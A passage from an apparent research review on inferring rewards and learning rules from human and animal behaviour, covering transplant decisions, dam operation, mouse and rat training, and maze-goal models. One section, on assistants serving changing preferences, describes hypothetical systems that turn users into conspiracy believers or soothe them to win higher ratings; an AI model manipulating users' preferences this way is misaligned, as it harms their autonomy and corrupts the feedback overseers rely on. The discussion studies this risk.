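The size of the updates is a better clue if Bob knows how Alice weighs evidence. Suppose she averages her payouts in the Bayesian way, and her initial uncertainty and the noise both have variance 1. After N plays of a machine, the next payout moves her estimate by 1/(N + 2) of the gap between that payout and her estimate. That is a tenth of the gap after 8 plays and a hundredth after 98. If her estimate still swings widely after a hundred plays, this kind of averaging can't explain it. But she may suspect that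 someone keeps adjusting the machine, in which case she would sensibly give recent payouts more weight. Her estimate would then keep changing indefinitely, even if her values stayed the same.

Bob could instead tell Alice the true average payout of each machine. If she was still learning about payouts, her choices should change abruptly and then settle, and any later drift would need another explanation. This assumes that she believes him and that the information changes only her beliefs. Information can sometimes change what a person values too. Someone who learns that a lottery ticket has the winning number will want that ticket because they already wanted the money. But a sociable person who learns that someone they loved has died may lose all desire for company, even though they haven't learned that company was less enjoyable than they thought.

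Changing the environment rules out the simplest changing-reward explanation, rₜ = α ln πₜ. Under this reward, every state has value 0 whatever the dynamics are, so Alice would play each move with the same probability under any rules. In the toy game with α = 1, a soft-optimal Alice who cares only about winning holds the centre 71% of the time and grabs the loose piece 29% of the time. If a house rule makes the grab lead to the strong position as well, she should choose each move half the time once she understands the rule, whereas under the reward α ln πₜ she would still hold the centre 71% of the time.

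But Bob can add reward shaping to α ln πₜ without affecting the fit to the original game, and one choice of shaping recovers the reward for winning. So he can't conclude from seeing 50% that her reward stayed the same, or from seeing 71% that it changed, since in the second case she may be playing out of habit.

### Changing a value on purpose

Animal psychologists avoid some of these problems by changing the value of a reward themselves. In an outcome-devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then takes the lever away and makes the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats. When the lever returns, pressing it delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn from the test that the lever now leads to worse food. All the rats have had the same experience with the lever, so if this rat presses less than rats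 whose food kept its value, the difference must come from the food's lower value.

A drop in lever pressing is informative, but steady pressing is only weak evidence that a rat's values haven't changed, because after long training rats often keep pressing for food they no longer want. In some experiments, rats whose hunger had changed adjusted their pressing only after eating the food in their new state, so even a real change of value may have to be learned before it affects behaviour. Results from making the rat ill are also ambiguous, since the rat may have come to dislike the food or may have learned that it is harmful.

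A more basic difficulty is that Bob would have to know what Alice plays for before he could devalue it, and that is what he is trying to find out. The experimenter already knows that the rat presses for food.

### Changing beliefs and liver transplants

Like most researchers who study observed learners, Hüyük and colleagues assume a single true reward. They attribute changes in behaviour to changes in the agent's beliefs about it.

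They model a doctor who must choose which patient receives a donated liver. Each possible match has a list of features x, and its true value is a weighted sum of them. The doctor's beliefs about the weights form a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. For each organ, the doctor draws a set of weights ρ from this distribution and picks a patient with probability proportional to exp(βρ·x). The doctor then experiences an outcome r with noise variance σ² and updates by Bayes' rule:

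Σ_new = ( Σ⁻¹ + xxᵀ/σ² )⁻¹

μ_new = Σ_new ( Σ⁻¹μ + rx/σ² )

The observer sees only the features and the choices. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true weights and the doctor's initial beliefs, and samples outcomes and weights that would explain the choices. It then adjusts the guess to make those samples more likely, and repeats.

A second version drops the Bayesian update and lets the mean belief follow a random walk in which large steps are unlikely. This is more flexible, but it no longer estimates the true weights, only the path of the beliefs. Its equations don't distinguish a belief about the weights from the weights themselves, so Hüyük and colleagues could have called the path "the doctor's values" and gotten the same numbers.

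They applied the second version to American liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. They sampled 2,500 of the 31,059 transplants left after filtering. For each one, they compared the patient who received the organ with two others on the waiting list at the time. They used eight features, including INR (a measure of blood clotting), creatinine (kidney function) and bilirubin (liver function).

In 2000, INR and creatinine had the least influence on the choices. Both became more important over the following years, less important towards the end of the decade and more important again from 2015. These shifts match the history of MELD, although the algorithm had no information about that history. MELD is a score for the severity of liver disease that gives these two features the most weight. It came into use in 2002. Doctors then increasingly used exceptions for conditions that the score misses, and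 these exceptions were capped in 2015.

The match is good evidence that the method detects real changes in practice. It is much weaker evidence that doctors changed their minds about which patients benefit most, because a doctor who follows a new allocation policy would leave the same record. Hüyük and colleagues say they don't claim to identify anyone's real intentions, and they warn against running the method first and looking for explanations of the trends afterwards. Bilirubin illustrates the problem. It is part of MELD but gained no importance until 2008. The researchers suggest that its relevance became clear only as patients got sicker, but the data don't test this explanation.

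To measure accuracy, they simulated learners on 500 organ arrivals, using real patient features. The table gives the average error in the estimated beliefs, summed over the eight weights.

| Simulated learner | Equal weights | One fixed reward | Five separate periods | Bayesian version | Random-walk version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian sampling | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.334 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Learns all at once | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.294 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
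| Learns steadily | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.282 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Learns, then slips back | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.278 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

Each version does best when its assumptions suit the learner. When the learning is sudden, the Bayesian version is hardly better than guessing equal weights. For the last two learners, assuming a single fixed reward does little harm. When the aim was to recover the true reward, ranking choices by time, as T-REX does, led to errors about three times as large as those from guessing equal weights. Patients arrive independently of the doctor's policy, so later results may be worse simply because the patients are sicker.

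All these learners have one true reward, so the table can't show whether the method would recognise a change of values. In a separate simulation, doctors prioritised whoever had waited longest for an organ, switched to prioritising by MELD for the middle third of the record, and then switched back. The random-walk version had an error of 0.308 and a method that looks for change points had 0.310, which is a tie given the spread between runs. An observer can therefore describe a change of priorities accurately and still label it a change of belief.

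### Changing priorities at Lake Como

Likmeta and colleagues (2021) make the opposite assumption in their change-point method. They divide a record into periods and assume that the agent is an expert with a different reward in each. An expert at an optimum can't gain from a small change of policy, so the gradient ∇ψω from LOGEL should be zero. For each possible period, they find the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that bring the gradient as close to zero as possible, allowing for sampling noise. They then choose the boundaries that give the best overall fit. The observer chooses the number of periods.

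This method treats any learning as a change of values. A gradient learner that is halfway to the optimum has a non-zero gradient under its true reward weights, so the method searches for other weights under which the learner's current policy would already be optimal.

Likmeta and colleagues applied the method to the dam that regulates Lake Como in northern Italy, using daily records from 1946 to 2010. The operator has to supply water to farms downstream, keep the lake from flooding the city of Como and avoid running low in a drought. A single reward fitted to the whole record has weights of 0.34 for water demand, 0.47 for floods and 0.19 for drought.

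With five periods, the first two, from 1946 to 1959, favour flood control. From 1960 to 1988, water demand has the largest weight, 0.47, and floods have 0.33. The lake reached its highest recorded level in 1987, and from 1989 to 2002 floods have a weight of 0.94. There were extreme droughts in the summers of 2003, 2005 and 2006, and from 2003 on drought has a weight of 0.59, demand has 0.41 and floods have zero.

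These events could plausibly change the operator's behaviour, but they may have done so by changing beliefs rather than values. Suppose the operator counts a flood as a loss of 10 units and thinks that keeping the lake high carries a 2% risk of one, so the expected loss is 0.2. If the flood of 1987 raises the operator's estimate of the risk to 6%, the expected loss rises to 0.6. An observer who still assumes a 2% risk will infer that the operator now cares three times as much about floods, when only the operator's estimate of the risk has changed.

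Likmeta and colleagues describe the first two periods as a time when the operator was learning to run a new dam, although their model contains no learning. They needed expert knowledge to settle on five periods, and they couldn't explain why the flood-control period began in 1989 rather than 1988. They also found that when almost all the weight goes to one feature, the usual cause is a poor choice of features, which may explain the weight of 0.94.

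### Whether tastes change at all

Some economists would reject changing tastes as an explanation from the start. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They admit that nobody can prove this directly. They defend it as a method, arguing that economists who attribute a change in behaviour to taste stop looking for a cause, while those who assume stable tastes keep looking for changes in prices and incomes.

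Stigler and Becker try to explain cases that seem to require changing tastes without assuming that tastes change. For example, people who listen to a lot of good music often want more of it. Stigler and Becker assume that people value appreciation, which they produce from listening time and skill, and that listening builds skill. If a listener's skill doubles, each unit of appreciation takes half as much time. Suppose demand is elastic enough that halving the time per unit quadruples the amount wanted. The listener then spends twice as long on music, with no change in taste.

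Heroin works the other way round, because past use makes it harder to produce what they call euphoria. If the amount of heroin needed per unit of euphoria doubles, and this reduces the amount of euphoria wanted by only 29%, heroin use rises by 41%. An observer could also check the theory's prediction that a tax will have little effect on how much addicts use of a harmful drug, and more effect on a beneficial habit.

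The taste stays fixed here because everything that changes is assigned to a hidden stock of skill or tolerance. An observer can do this with any changing reward. If rₜ varies with some quantity c, adding c to the state gives a fixed reward r(s,a,c). Whether tastes are stable therefore depends partly on how the state is defined, and a claim that they are stable is informative only if it also restricts what c can be and how it changes.

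Philosophers describe the disagreement in terms of fundamental preferences, which are those not derived from another preference and a belief. Wanting a particular lottery ticket because you believe it will win is a derived preference. Dietrich and List (2011) observe that standard models of rational choice can't represent genuine preference change because they hold fundamental preferences fixed, and propose a model that allows such change.

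Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, sets out three accounts. In the first, only the person's information changes. In the second, prior beliefs can change too, while fundamental desires stay fixed. The third lets those desires change as well. The dam operator could fit any of them, because each kind of change would lead to a lower lake. The flood of 1987 might have given the operator new evidence about how often the lake floods, changed the operator's view of what a given lake level implies, or made the operator care more about the people of Como.

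*The kinematics of belief and desire* treats preference change as a matter of judgement and making up one's mind, not a mechanical product of existing desires and new information. If that is right, Bob might be unable to predict what Alice will want next even if he knows all her earlier preferences and everything she has learned since.

### Whose preferences an assistant should serve

An assistant that has to act on Alice's preferences needs to know whether her choices changed because she learned more or because her values changed. If she learned more, her later choices are usually the better guide to what she wanted all along. But if her values changed, her earlier and later selves want different things, and more data about either won't determine which self's preferences the assistant should follow.

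Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model the second situation. They add to the usual decision process a cognitive state θ, which determines how the person evaluates each action. The system's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world:

P(s', θ' | s, θ, a)

The cognitive state covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The model therefore applies whether the person learned something or came to want something else, but it doesn't distinguish between the two.

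In one of their examples, a system can show a user conspiracy theories. The user doesn't want this and rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns the user into a believer, who rates each later one at 100. A system that adds up the ratings as they come in will convert the user if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that always uses the initial ratings will leave this user alone, but it would keep showing theories to someone who already believed them, and would even reconvert a believer who had lost interest.

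Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system and find a weakness in each:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores objections to how they got there |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | Rules out helping them improve on that |
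| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic | The present person, one step ahead | Still permits clickbait |
| Privileged | One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every possible version | Often permits only inaction |

Putting θ into the state, as Stigler and Becker do with musical skill, would make the reward fixed again but, as Carroll and colleagues point out, wouldn't remove the problem. If the reward in the enlarged state is just each moment's rating, the result is the real-time objective, and maximizing it converts the user in the example.

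Knowing why a person changed would help with some of these choices. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who asks an assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If a doctor has since told them that their health problem is gone, they may care about their health as much as before and simply have better information. If they have stopped caring about their health, the assistant faces a conflict between two sets of values. And if the assistant soothed their worries because satisfied users give higher ratings, it partly caused the new request.

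An observer who assumes that all change is learning would treat the three cases alike and favor the later request. This assumption is dangerous for an assistant, because it would treat any successful manipulation as evidence that the user now knows better. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's evaluations develop when the system acts with how they would have developed if it had done nothing. The assistant can observe only one of these outcomes for any one user.

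## Inferring learning rules from animal and human training data

In a typical laboratory experiment on learning, the experimenter sets the reward, so nobody has to infer it. A mouse gets a drop of water for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Researchers have to infer how the mouse uses this feedback to make better choices. This reverses Bob's problem, and it lets researchers check the learning rules that observers assume by comparing each rule with thousands of recorded choices by real learners.

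### Decision weights that change on every trial

Much of this work uses a task from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of neuroscience laboratories that train mice in the same way. A striped pattern, sometimes too faint to see, appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to report the side.

Roy, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments*, introduced PsyTrack, a method that describes an animal's policy with a few weights and estimates them for every trial. In a simple version for this task, s is the contrast of the pattern, positive on the right and negative on the left:

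P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁s + w₂)))

The weight w₁ is the mouse's sensitivity to the pattern, and w₂ is its bias towards one side. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5, the mouse turns right 92% of the time when a full-contrast pattern appears on the right, and 18% of the time when one appears on the left.

A single choice can't determine two weights, so PsyTrack assumes that they drift slowly:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + ηₜ

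Each component of ηₜ is normally distributed noise with mean zero and its own variance. The method first finds the variances that make the whole record of choices most probable, then finds the most probable path of the weights. It also lets the weights change more between sessions, in case the animal forgets or consolidates something overnight.

The weights show changes in policy that don't appear in accuracy. One mouse performed at chance for nine sessions, but its policy kept shifting between a preference for the left and a preference for the right, regardless of the pattern on the screen. It began to use the pattern in the tenth session and reached about 80% accuracy by the sixteenth. In another task, rats compared the loudness of two tones. At first their choices depended mostly on bias and on the previous trial. During one early stretch, one rat went right on only 16% of the trials where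 right was correct but the previous choice and the previous correct answer were both left. The rats also tended to repeat their last choice whether or not it had been rewarded, a habit called perseverance.

PsyTrack doesn't explain why the weights change. Its estimates also need careful interpretation because it smooths them, using later choices as well as earlier ones. When the experimenters alternated between blocks with mostly left and mostly right patterns, a trained mouse seemed to shift its bias just before each switch. Roy and colleagues attribute most of this apparent anticipation to the smoothing. Neighbouring estimates are also strongly correlated, so *Noise-induced hearing loss delays auditory learning*, which fitted PsyTrack to 94,871 trials, ran its statistical tests on one summary value per animal.

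### Splitting each change into learning and noise

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, add a learning rule to the drift:

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = vₜ + ηₜ

Their main candidate for v is REINFORCE. For weight k it gives

vₖ = αₖ (r − βₖ) ε (1 − p) xₖ

Here r is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for an error, and p is the probability of the choice the mouse made. The sign ε is +1 for a right turn and −1 for a left turn, and xₖ is the contrast for the sensitivity weight and 1 for the bias weight. The basic rule has no baseline βₖ, so the mouse learns nothing from errors.

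Ashwood and colleagues compared a model with no learning to three versions of REINFORCE: one with a single learning rate, one with a separate rate for each weight, and one with separate rates and baselines. They also tested two related rules, one that averages over the choices the animal might have made and one that learns from the correct answer whatever the animal did. They used the first 6,000 trials of 13 mice on the pattern task and of 19 rats on the tone task.

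For most of the mice, separate learning rates fitted much better than a single one, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. In the version with baselines, every mouse changed its bias faster than its sensitivity. These mice therefore weren't following the plain gradient. The best-fitting rule varied from mouse to mouse, but the one with baselines fitted best for more mice than any other.

The paper's headline numbers are the share of each weight change that lies along the direction the rule prescribes, which averaged 30% for REINFORCE with one learning rate and 92% with baselines. These percentages are harder to interpret than they look because, with only two weights, a random direction would capture half of the squared change on average, and the measure counts backward steps as well as forward ones. In a simulation where REINFORCE was the true rule, the share was only 53%. The learning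 component alone traced nearly the whole path of the weights in all 13 mice, which is better evidence for the baselines.

The effect of the baselines is easiest to see in a single trial. Suppose a full-contrast pattern is on the right and the mouse is equally likely to turn either way. The table gives the change in the mouse's sensitivity weight, in units of the learning rate.

| Baseline | After a correct turn | After a wrong turn | Average |
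|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.25 |
| −0.5 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The average doesn't depend on the baseline. But a negative baseline makes a mouse more likely to repeat a mistake it has just made. Many of the fitted baselines were negative, and others were above 1, which makes a mouse less likely to repeat a correct choice. The baselines therefore add swings that follow the animal's recent choices and cancel out in the long run. Some of the 92% probably describes these swings rather than progress towards more water.

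The formula is also ambiguous in a familiar way, because only r − β affects the updates. If both weights have a baseline of −0.5, the mouse learns exactly like a mouse with no baseline that values a correct turn at 1.5 and a wrong one at 0.5, perhaps because it likes turning the wheel. The experimenter controls the water but not what else the mouse finds rewarding, so even here the rule and the reward are hard to separate completely.

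Ashwood and colleagues also simulated learners under four of the models and fitted all four models to each learner. All sixteen fits tracked the weights accurately, but they attributed very different shares of the changes to learning and to noise. So an observer can know a learner's policy on every trial and still infer the wrong learning rule. The penalised fit identified the true model each time, but this method can only identify a model that someone has already proposed as a candidate.

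### A neural network in place of the rule

Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, drop the list of candidates. They keep the formula for choices and let a network with two hidden layers work out the update:

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = f(wₜ, xₜ, yₜ, rₜ)

where yₜ is the animal's choice. Training adjusts f until the weights it produces make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A second version passes the same inputs through a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier trials, so an update can depend on more than the latest outcome.

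They first tested the method on simulated mice that used REINFORCE. In the rule the network recovered, learning slowed as the sensitivity weight grew, and the mice learned more from strong patterns than from faint ones and nothing from errors. The network's accuracy improved with more data. They then simulated a rule whose updates were larger after several rewarded trials in a row. The recurrent network recovered this dependence, but the simpler network, which receives only the current trial as input, could not.

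Liu and colleagues fitted each model to some real mice and used it to predict the choices of others. The table gives the total log-likelihood of those choices; higher (less negative) is better.

| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −60,576 |
| Small recurrent network that predicts choices directly | −60,564 |
| REINFORCE with trial history | −60,504 |
| Learned rule, current trial only | −60,360 |
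| The same, with the previous trial added | −60,168 |
| Learned rule with memory | −59,892 |

The best model improves on REINFORCE by only 1.1%. The improvement is consistent across mice, but an observer who had fitted only REINFORCE would have seen little sign that it was the wrong model.

The learned rules differ from REINFORCE in more ways than this small gap suggests. After errors, the updates went in the direction that lowers accuracy, so the negative baseline appeared without anyone building it in. Updates also differed between the left and right sides. In the model with memory, updates grew with the number of consecutive rewarded trials before them, up to at least four.

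Liu and colleagues repeated the fits from different random starting points. The resulting rules differed slightly but predicted about equally well and had the same main features. The causes of these features are less certain. A run of rewards could mean that the mouse was alert, and an alert mouse might learn more from any trial. Liu and colleagues suggest that the negative baseline could come from perseverance, forgetting or a mismatch between the model and the mouse.

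They also fit one rule to all the animals. When they simulated a mixed group of learners, the network recovered a rule somewhere between the true ones, so the rule inferred from the mice may not describe any particular mouse. Performance also fell sharply when simulated decisions depended on inputs multiplied together, which the formula for choices can't represent.

### Repetition that looks like learning

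Perseverance, the tendency to repeat choices, causes a similar problem in studies of people. Many researchers fit a Q-learning model with separate learning rates for outcomes that are better and worse than expected, and conclude that people learn more from the better ones. In 2018, Kentaro Katahira showed that perseverance alone can produce this result in someone who learns equally from both.

A habit of repeating choices can look like learning more from good news than from bad. Suppose two people each pick an arm twice, win 1 the first time and lose 1 the second, and have never tried the other arm. All values start at zero. The first person has a learning rate of 0.5 for good news and 0.2 for bad, so the arm's value goes to 0.5 and then to 0.2, and they still slightly prefer it. The second has a rate of 0.5 for both, so the value ends at −0.25, but a habit of repeating choices can offset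 this. If β = 2 and the habit adds 0.9 to the log-odds, both people pick the arm again 60% of the time. After two losses, the first person picks it again 33% of the time and the second 35%. After two wins, the probabilities are 82% and 92%. An experimenter can tell the two people apart, but only with a model that allows for both explanations.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021) built such a model in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*. In simulations, fitting it identified the true cause, whereas fitting a model with only one of the two mechanisms tended to indicate that mechanism whether or not it was present. They then ran an online experiment with 143 people in each of two versions, one showing the outcome of the chosen option and the other showing both outcomes. In both versions, the usual asymmetry appeared when the model left out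 perseverance. It disappeared when the model let several past choices affect the next one, but not when only the most recent choice could.

They reanalysed two published datasets that other researchers had used as evidence of asymmetric learning. In the first, from a very similar task, the asymmetry vanished in one version and shrank in the other. In the second, people did learn more from bad news than from good, and perseverance was close to zero. That experiment included forced choices and options with different levels of risk, which may explain why its results differed.

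The wider dispute isn't settled. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* argues that the asymmetry is a real feature of learning that recurs across contexts and species. The estimates also depend on starting beliefs. In *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, the two learning rates looked about equal until the researchers let people's initial expectations vary, and then bad news had the larger effect.

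Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, goes further and asks whether people in a common type of experiment learn values from rewards at all. Participants saw pictures one at a time and had to find out which of three keys was correct for each. Each block used two to six pictures. A person can easily hold two answers in working memory but not six, so any slower kind of learning should show up in the larger sets.

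Collins examined which errors people made. Each picture has two wrong keys, and someone who learns from feedback should avoid the one they have tried more often. People did this when there were few pictures, but with six, the tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that had blocks of that size. In two datasets, late errors were actually more likely to be ones that people had made before.

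Models that combined working memory with Q-learning couldn't reproduce this pattern, even when the Q-learning part ignored errors completely. The best model replaced Q-learning with a habit:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α(1 − H(s,a))

Habit strength, the strength of the link between picture s and key a, rises each time the person presses that key, whether the answer is right or wrong. The model allows a smaller α after errors, but the link still gets stronger. If the key's Q-value and habit strength both start at ⅓ and α = 0.1, five wrong presses of that key lower its Q-value to 0.20 and raise its habit strength to 0.61.

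The habit can't learn the task alone, because it only strengthens what the person already does. But if working memory leads the person to choose the right key often enough, that key gets the most practice and becomes the habitual choice. In simulated two-choice tasks, the result looked much like ordinary reward learning, which could be why researchers had confused the two.

The memory-and-habit model fitted best in all seven datasets, with 594 people in total, including children and patients with schizophrenia. One dataset used unreliable feedback, which should encourage people to average over many outcomes. Collins doesn't rule out value learning. A model with all three processes fits worse but can also reproduce the errors, and other tasks might bring out a process that these don't.

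Like the negative baseline in mice, the habit rule strengthens a choice even after an error. The negative baseline may be another case of the problem Katahira described. The model of Ashwood and colleagues has no term for repeating the last choice, so if a mouse tends to repeat its choices, the fitted model could wrongly imply that errors shift its bias weight toward the incorrect choice.

Automatic searches for learning models also suggest a role for memory. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, an AI system found short programs that predict people's choices among four arms paying 1 to 100 points. The researchers automatically removed parts of the program's update for the chosen arm to see which ones mattered. They found that the update could simply overwrite the old value with the latest payout, although it had looked like standard gradual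 learning. The values of the other arms drifted towards an average of recent rewards. The program therefore makes the unusual prediction that a high payout on the last trial encourages a person to repeat the choice, while high payouts before that encourage switching.

A person like this would keep changing their mind after hundreds of trials. If Bob assumed they were doing the Bayesian averaging described in the previous section, he might mistake the effects of a short memory for a change of values.

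### Evidence from neural activity

Two learning rules can produce similar behaviour while changing the brain in different ways. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, Schmid and Murray, 2022) proposes a test based on experiments in which a monkey moves a cursor with its brain activity. A decoder turns the activity of the recorded neurons into movement. The experimenters choose the decoder, so they know exactly how each neuron affects the cursor, but the monkey doesn't.

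The paper compares two kinds of learning. In supervised learning, the brain uses the direction of the cursor's error and its own estimate of what each neuron does. In reinforcement learning, the brain tries random variations and keeps those that bring the cursor closer to the target, so it doesn't need to estimate what each neuron does.

In a simple example with two neurons, only the first moves the cursor to the right. If the cursor needs to go further right, reinforcement learning will on average raise only the first neuron's activity. A supervised learner with an incorrect model, in which both neurons move the cursor right in proportions of 0.8 to 0.6, will raise both. The cursor improves either way, but the change in the second neuron, which doesn't affect the cursor, shows that the rule is supervised.

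Portes and colleagues tested this idea on simulated networks that learned to reach four targets and then had to relearn with a new decoder. They estimated how the network's activity changed from one moment to the next, before and after relearning, and compared the difference between the two estimates with each rule's predictions. The rule that matched better was usually the true one, even when they had to estimate the network's internal model of its neurons from earlier activity.

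The test failed when those beliefs were nearly correct, because the two rules then predict the same changes. It also misidentified reinforcement learning when strong visual feedback drove the network, and couldn't reliably identify supervised learning when the noise in the network varied in only a few directions. Real recordings would add difficulties, such as several kinds of learning happening in different brain areas at once.

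*Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) trains classifiers to recognise classes of learning rules from summary statistics of simulated networks. Its results suggest that recording several hundred units repeatedly over the course of learning might be enough to identify the class of rule. However, the classifiers need training examples with known rules, and nobody has those for a brain.

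Habits that ignore reward have some direct biological support. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a finding that dopamine in a rear part of the striatum, a region involved in learning, signals how unexpected an action was rather than how unexpected its reward was. Such a signal could drive the habit in Collins's model.

### Using these rules to infer a reward

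These results show how assuming a textbook learning rule could distort the reward inferred from a real learner. A constant baseline matters little if Bob averages a mouse's updates over many trials, because it cancels out. But separate learning rates don't cancel out, so he would overestimate how much the mouse cares about whatever it adjusts fastest, which in these experiments was its bias.

Habits are a bigger problem because they remove the information about rewards that an observer could get from watching someone learn. The bandit methods rely on learners giving up on worse arms sooner, but in Collins's model, the strength of a habit depends only on how often the person has made that choice. A key worth 100 points and a key worth 1 would end up with equally strong habits if the person had pressed them equally often. Bob could still usually identify the correct key, since most late choices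 are right, but he couldn't tell how much it was worth. If he assumed Q-learning, he would also conclude that a wrong key was rewarding if someone kept pressing it.

Choices controlled by working memory show most clearly what the person learned from feedback, such as switching immediately after a first mistake when there are only two pictures to remember. Bob should therefore want records of easy tasks as well as hard ones, and know how much the learner had to keep in mind.

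He could also estimate the rule first in tasks with known rewards, as Shah and colleagues did for simulated planners. This only works if the rule carries over to the new task. People's rules seem to depend on the task, judging by the mixed results on asymmetry and by how differently Collins's participants treated errors in small and large sets. Bob would therefore need to estimate the rule from the same person, in a task very close to the one he cares about.

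## Inferring goals that vary over time from animal and human behaviour

In the laboratory tasks above, the experimenter chose the reward. A mouse that wanders freely through a maze has its own goals, which may change as it drinks, tires or gets curious. Several groups of neuroscientists have therefore built IRL models in which the reward changes, and most have used the same recordings of mice in a labyrinth. Their models treat every change in behaviour as a change of goal. Learning can always explain the same changes, so the results depend heavily on how well the mice already knew the maze.

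### The labyrinth recordings

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze and left the mouse alone for seven hours. The maze branches six times from a single entrance and ends in 64 dead ends, for 127 positions in all. Ten mice were thirsty, and one dead end had a port that gave them a drop of water at most once every 90 seconds. Ten others had food and water in their cages and got no water in the maze.

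All the thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. Their rate of wrong turns then fell by almost two thirds over the first ten or so drops of water. Late in the night, about 75% of their walks from the entrance to the port were perfect, which takes six correct choices with three options each. In at least five of the ten mice, some of the improvement came suddenly. One found the port after 75 seconds but didn't start taking long direct routes there from other parts of the maze until after 2,070 seconds.

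### Goals with drifting weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward at time t as a weighted sum of a few fixed maps:

rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s)

Each goal map uₖ gives a value to every position, and its weight αₖ,ₜ sets how much that goal counts at time t. If one map has a 1 at the water port and another has a 1 at the entrance, weights of 3 and 1 make the water port three times as attractive as the entrance. Like the decision weights in PsyTrack, these weights follow a random walk in which large jumps are unlikely.

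In the model, the mouse at each moment follows the soft-optimal Boltzmann policy for its current reward. The model computes this policy as though that reward will last forever, so the mouse never plans to drink first and go home afterwards.

To fit the model, the observer starts with random maps and weights. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the maps to make the recorded moves more probable, with a penalty on large map values. Then it holds the maps fixed and adjusts the weights, with a penalty on sudden changes. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. The observer uses held-out trajectories to choose the number of maps, the discount factor and the strength of the penalties.

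Ashwood and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated trajectories in a 5 × 5 grid, with a water goal that faded over 50 steps and a home goal that grew. With two maps, the model needs 150 numbers, whereas a separate reward for every square at every step would need 1,250. The model accurately recovered both maps and how both weights changed over time, apart from differences that can't affect behaviour, such as doubling a map and halving its weights. It predicted held-out trajectories as well with two maps as with three. The simulated agent knew the grid and planned exactly as the model assumes, so the test doesn't show whether the model would work for an animal that is still learning its surroundings.

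For the real mice, they selected 200 similar trajectories from the thirsty group and 207 from the other group, and fitted one set of weights per group. Two maps were enough for each group, and the model predicted held-out trajectories much better than two methods that assume a fixed reward. The thirsty mice had a water map and a home map. The port was the most rewarding place at first, but home overtook it after about six seconds. The other mice had a home map and an "explore" map. The explore map was rewarding in many places, especially at one position near the entrance, but very unrewarding at the entrance itself. The port was no more rewarding to these mice than an average position.

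Ashwood and colleagues attribute the thirsty mice's change to satiation and fatigue, but six seconds seems very short for either. Experienced mice can reach the port in two seconds, and after they drink their drop, the port stays dry for 90 seconds. A mouse with a fixed plan to drink and then leave the empty port would produce much the same weights.

### Goals that switch

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) models an animal as switching between a small number of separate rewards, called intentions. The chance of each switch depends only on the current intention. The observer alternates between estimating how probable each intention was at every step and refitting each reward to the steps, weighted by that intention's probabilities.

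Suppose a thirsty mouse moves towards the port 90% of the time and a tired one 10% of the time, and each intention has a 95% chance of lasting to the next step. If the observer is 90% sure that the mouse is thirsty, one step away from the port lowers this to 41%, and a second lowers it to 7%. (The full method also takes later steps into account.)

Zhu and colleagues used the same selected trajectories and predicted held-out data better than dynamic IRL did for both groups. Two intentions scored best on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. The thirsty mice had a "thirsty" intention, which led straight to the port and dominated early on, and a "tired" one, which led back to the entrance. The other mice had an "exploring" intention and a "tired" one.

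They conclude that goals change in steps rather than smoothly, but the methods they compare also differ in other ways. In their simulated grid world, their method beat dynamic IRL even when each had a single fixed reward, so part of the advantage comes from how they solve for the reward. Dynamic IRL also gives all trajectories the same weights at a given second. If one mouse turns for home abruptly at four seconds and another at eight, the shared weights will change gradually, and a model that lets each mouse switch at its own time will predict better.

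*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds two kinds of memory in a model called SWIRL. The chance of switching goals depends on where the animal is, and the reward can depend on the animal's previous position as well as its current one. This lets the model represent a port that is worth visiting but not worth staying at. In a simulated grid with such a port, only the version with both kinds of memory recovered the rewards accurately.

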